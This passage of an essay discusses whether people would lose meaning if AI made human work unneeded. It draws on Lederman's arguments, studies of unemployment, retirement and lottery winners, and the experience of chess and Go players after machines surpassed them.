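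Lederman gives two reasons. The first is that most work is much worse than the engineer's ideal. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post praising "lying flat", or doing as he pleased instead of working, and it spread rapidly among overworked young Chinese. The second is that he finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease because it would deprive you of the chance to be a hero.

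Other goods could then make up for the loss. People would still have love and friendship, and they could travel to Mars and enjoy better art than any human has made. They could set themselves difficult projects, as Danaher recommends, and work on their own characters, which Lederman thinks no machine can do for them. Some understanding would be worth having even if a machine had reached it first, since people would still need to weigh arguments to make up their own minds.

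A person can reasonably grieve a loss that was for the better. Lederman's wife comes from Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where the local dialects are dying out. These dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and names for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. The old people miss that life but do not want it back, because they could not be sure of a meal then. Lederman expects to feel much the same about work.

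He does not find this very consoling. He trained to produce knowledge rather than acquire it, and he would not know how to be proud of a life of games, art and family. He thinks his children's generation will manage better, but another of his doubts would trouble them too. He is a minor figure in the search for knowledge, but he understands enough of it to feel part of a common effort. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter fears that a superintelligence might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. If so, people could not feel part of what it was doing, however well it treated them.

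Lederman's argument is weakest where he claims that love, art and travel would more than compensate for the loss of service, because he offers no way to compare them. Someone who feels useless may also get less enjoyment from travel, even to Mars.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how many people would feel as Lederman does. One thought it was sheltered to believe that most people could find purpose in hobbies. Lederman replied that academics are often worse at doing so than others, because they love their jobs. Another reader, retired for over four years, spent his time on films, books and video games. He looked for no meaning in any of it and was happy.

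In *Work Quake*, experts too disagree about how people will cope with AI. James Hutson, who runs AI research at an American university, estimates that about 30 per cent of people see it as a threat to their identity and purpose as well as their jobs. The Canadian researcher Stephen Downes expects people to adapt easily, and suspects that much of the worry comes from a professional elite that is losing its position.

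### Useful, difficult or first

A physicist whose hobby is caving pointed out to Lederman that deep caves are among the last unmapped places on Earth that a person can explore. Suppose an explorer spends a month mapping one. Her map will be useful to rescuers, the descent was a difficult achievement, and she discovered a place where nobody had been. Now suppose a drone could have made a better map in an afternoon.

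The explorer would no longer be useful to the rescuers. Many useful people are already replaceable. A nurse doesn't conclude that her work is worthless because a colleague can cover her shift when she is sick. But somebody has to work that shift, whereas nobody would have to map the cave. The explorer could still be useful to people who wanted her in particular, such as a nephew who would like his aunt to take him underground. Lederman thinks the value of helping each other in small ways might outweigh a robot's ability to do it better. This is plausible for small kindnesses but not for surgery, since hardly anyone would choose a worse surgeon out of affection.

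The descent would be as hard as ever, but its difficulty might count for less. People admire a marathon runner even though a bus is faster. They are more likely to pity William Shanks, a British mathematician whom Lederman mentions. In 1873 Shanks calculated pi to 707 digits by hand, almost 200 of them wrong, and later spent years on a table that a machine could have made in a day by the 1940s. The runner wanted to run the distance herself, but Shanks presumably wanted the numbers. Difficult projects therefore lose much of their value when a machine could do them easily, unless the person cares about doing them herself.

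If the drone went first, the explorer could only be the first human to enter the cave. That might still be worth a good deal, since people would celebrate the first person on Mars even though machines have been landing there for decades. In mathematics, the equivalent would be the first person to understand a machine's proof. That takes talent, but it sounds more like being an excellent student than a discoverer.

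### Work without the wage

The classic study of unemployment is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. It describes an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had nobody in work. The villagers had more free time and did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although it had stopped charging for them. Men drifted through the day and often stopped as they walked down the street. Women, whom the study describes as unpaid rather than unemployed, moved faster because they still had households to run.

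The contrast between the men and the women suggests that being needed at home gave the women some protection. But the whole village was very poor, and hunger and worry could explain much of the apathy. Families who were coping had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while the most apathetic families had about 19.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and money in a randomised trial with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave one group a weekly cash payment, offered another a simple job that paid the same amount, and used a third as the control. The job raised people's well-being substantially more than cash alone did, and 66 per cent of those with jobs said they would go on working for a time without pay.

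This is good evidence that even very poor people can get something besides money from a job, but it does not show that the extra benefit came from being needed. Jahoda later argued that employment also gives people a timetable, company, a status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. A choir could provide most of these even if nobody needed it. The refugees also had few other ways to fill their days, so a job may have helped them more than it would help someone with friends, money and a library.

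An experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) comes closer to isolating a sense of purpose. They paid students to build Lego figures, paying slightly less for each successive one. Some students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk, while others watched the experimenter take each one apart as they built the next. The first group built an average of 10.6 figures before stopping, and the second built 7.2. Nobody needed the figures. The students may only have wanted their work to last a little while, and a machine that made better figures might not have put them off.

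### Retirement and lottery prizes

Most retired people have an income without doing paid work. Studies disagree about how retirement affects their health. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rose by about 2 per cent as soon as they turned 62 and could claim Social Security. Peter Eibich (2015) found that retirement improved people's health in Germany, partly because they slept and exercised more and had less stress. The effect probably depends on how lonely or tired people are and whether they liked their jobs.

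*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, followed Germans into retirement. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life as before. People who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied, although their days changed little and no employer had needed them before or after. They were only now seen as retired, which is respectable, instead of unemployed, which people look down on. Much of the misery of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what others expect. That part of the misery might disappear in a society where nobody was expected to work.

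Lottery winners show what people do when they need a wage less. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or about 11,000 kronor a year for a prize of a million. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

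Most lottery winners evidently do not quit work as soon as they can. Some may value being needed, but others may want more money or may not have won enough to retire on. A winner who quit could usually look for another job if she became bored, and employers would still have some use for her. She would have chosen not to be needed, which is easier to live with than having no choice.

### Chess and Go

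Chess players have lived with superior machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Skidelsky's 2018 lecture, optimists still took comfort in the belief that the best player and the best computer together would beat the best computer alone. In ordinary games today, a human partner adds little, if anything, to a leading program. Chess is still more popular than ever. By 2025, Chess.com had over 200 million registered accounts, though many must be inactive.

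One reader of Lederman's essay complained, however, that computers had made the world chess championship less interesting by turning so much of it into technical preparation. He thought this was one reason people were taking up Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Players cannot memorise a machine's opening moves for every arrangement, so they have to work out their own at the board.

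In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one. He retired three years later. Lederman quotes him as saying that losing to AI meant his "entire world was collapsing", because even the best human player would now face something unbeatable. Lee still had his income, his fame and an occupation when he lost, so his case is an unusually pure example of metaphysical redundancy.

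Other professionals carried on, learning from the machines while still thinking for themselves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made markedly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had played before.

These games are good evidence that a difficult activity can keep its value after machines surpass people at it. They are much weaker evidence about usefulness, because nobody needed chess moves in the first place. Lederman points out that people did not give up the high jump when aeroplanes arrived. His critic replied that spectators of the high jump care about the person jumping, whereas audiences for art care about the finished work. Lederman accepted the difference but thought people could learn to value art and ideas more as they value sport. If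 they did, a scientist might enjoy her work as much as a chess player does, but patients would not need it, because machines would provide their cures.

### A society in which nobody is needed

All of these people lived in societies that still needed human work. The unemployed of Marienthal knew that other towns had factories, and German pensioners could look back on having done their share. Lee Sedol lost his place at the top of one game while people were still better than machines at most other things.

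A society in which nobody was needed could therefore be easier or harder to live in than these cases suggest. The German retirement study suggests it might be easier, because nobody would be ashamed of having no job. But it might be harder because a person who felt useless in one place could not become useful in another, whereas the unemployed man in Marienthal could at least hope that the factory would reopen.

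Researchers could learn more by repeating the refugee trial with everyone collecting information about water supplies for the same pay, with the same hours and company. They would truthfully tell half the participants that engineers would use the results to repair pumps, and the other half that sensors had already given the engineers better figures. If the first group was still much happier after a year, being needed would matter in itself. If the two groups felt much the same, most of the benefit would seem to come from the timetable, the company and the activity.

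The trial would be even more informative in a town where everyone had a secure income for life and machines already did most of the work, but no such town exists. Even there, researchers would have to follow the children as well as their parents, because adults who had grown up valuing work might grieve for it while their children didn't understand why.

Go could provide a first test of that difference between generations. Researchers could compare how many professionals who began their careers before and after 2016 had quit by the same age, and how much the rest enjoyed playing. If Lederman is right, the older players should have found the change harder, since someone who took up the game in 2017 has never played at a time when the best player in the world was human.
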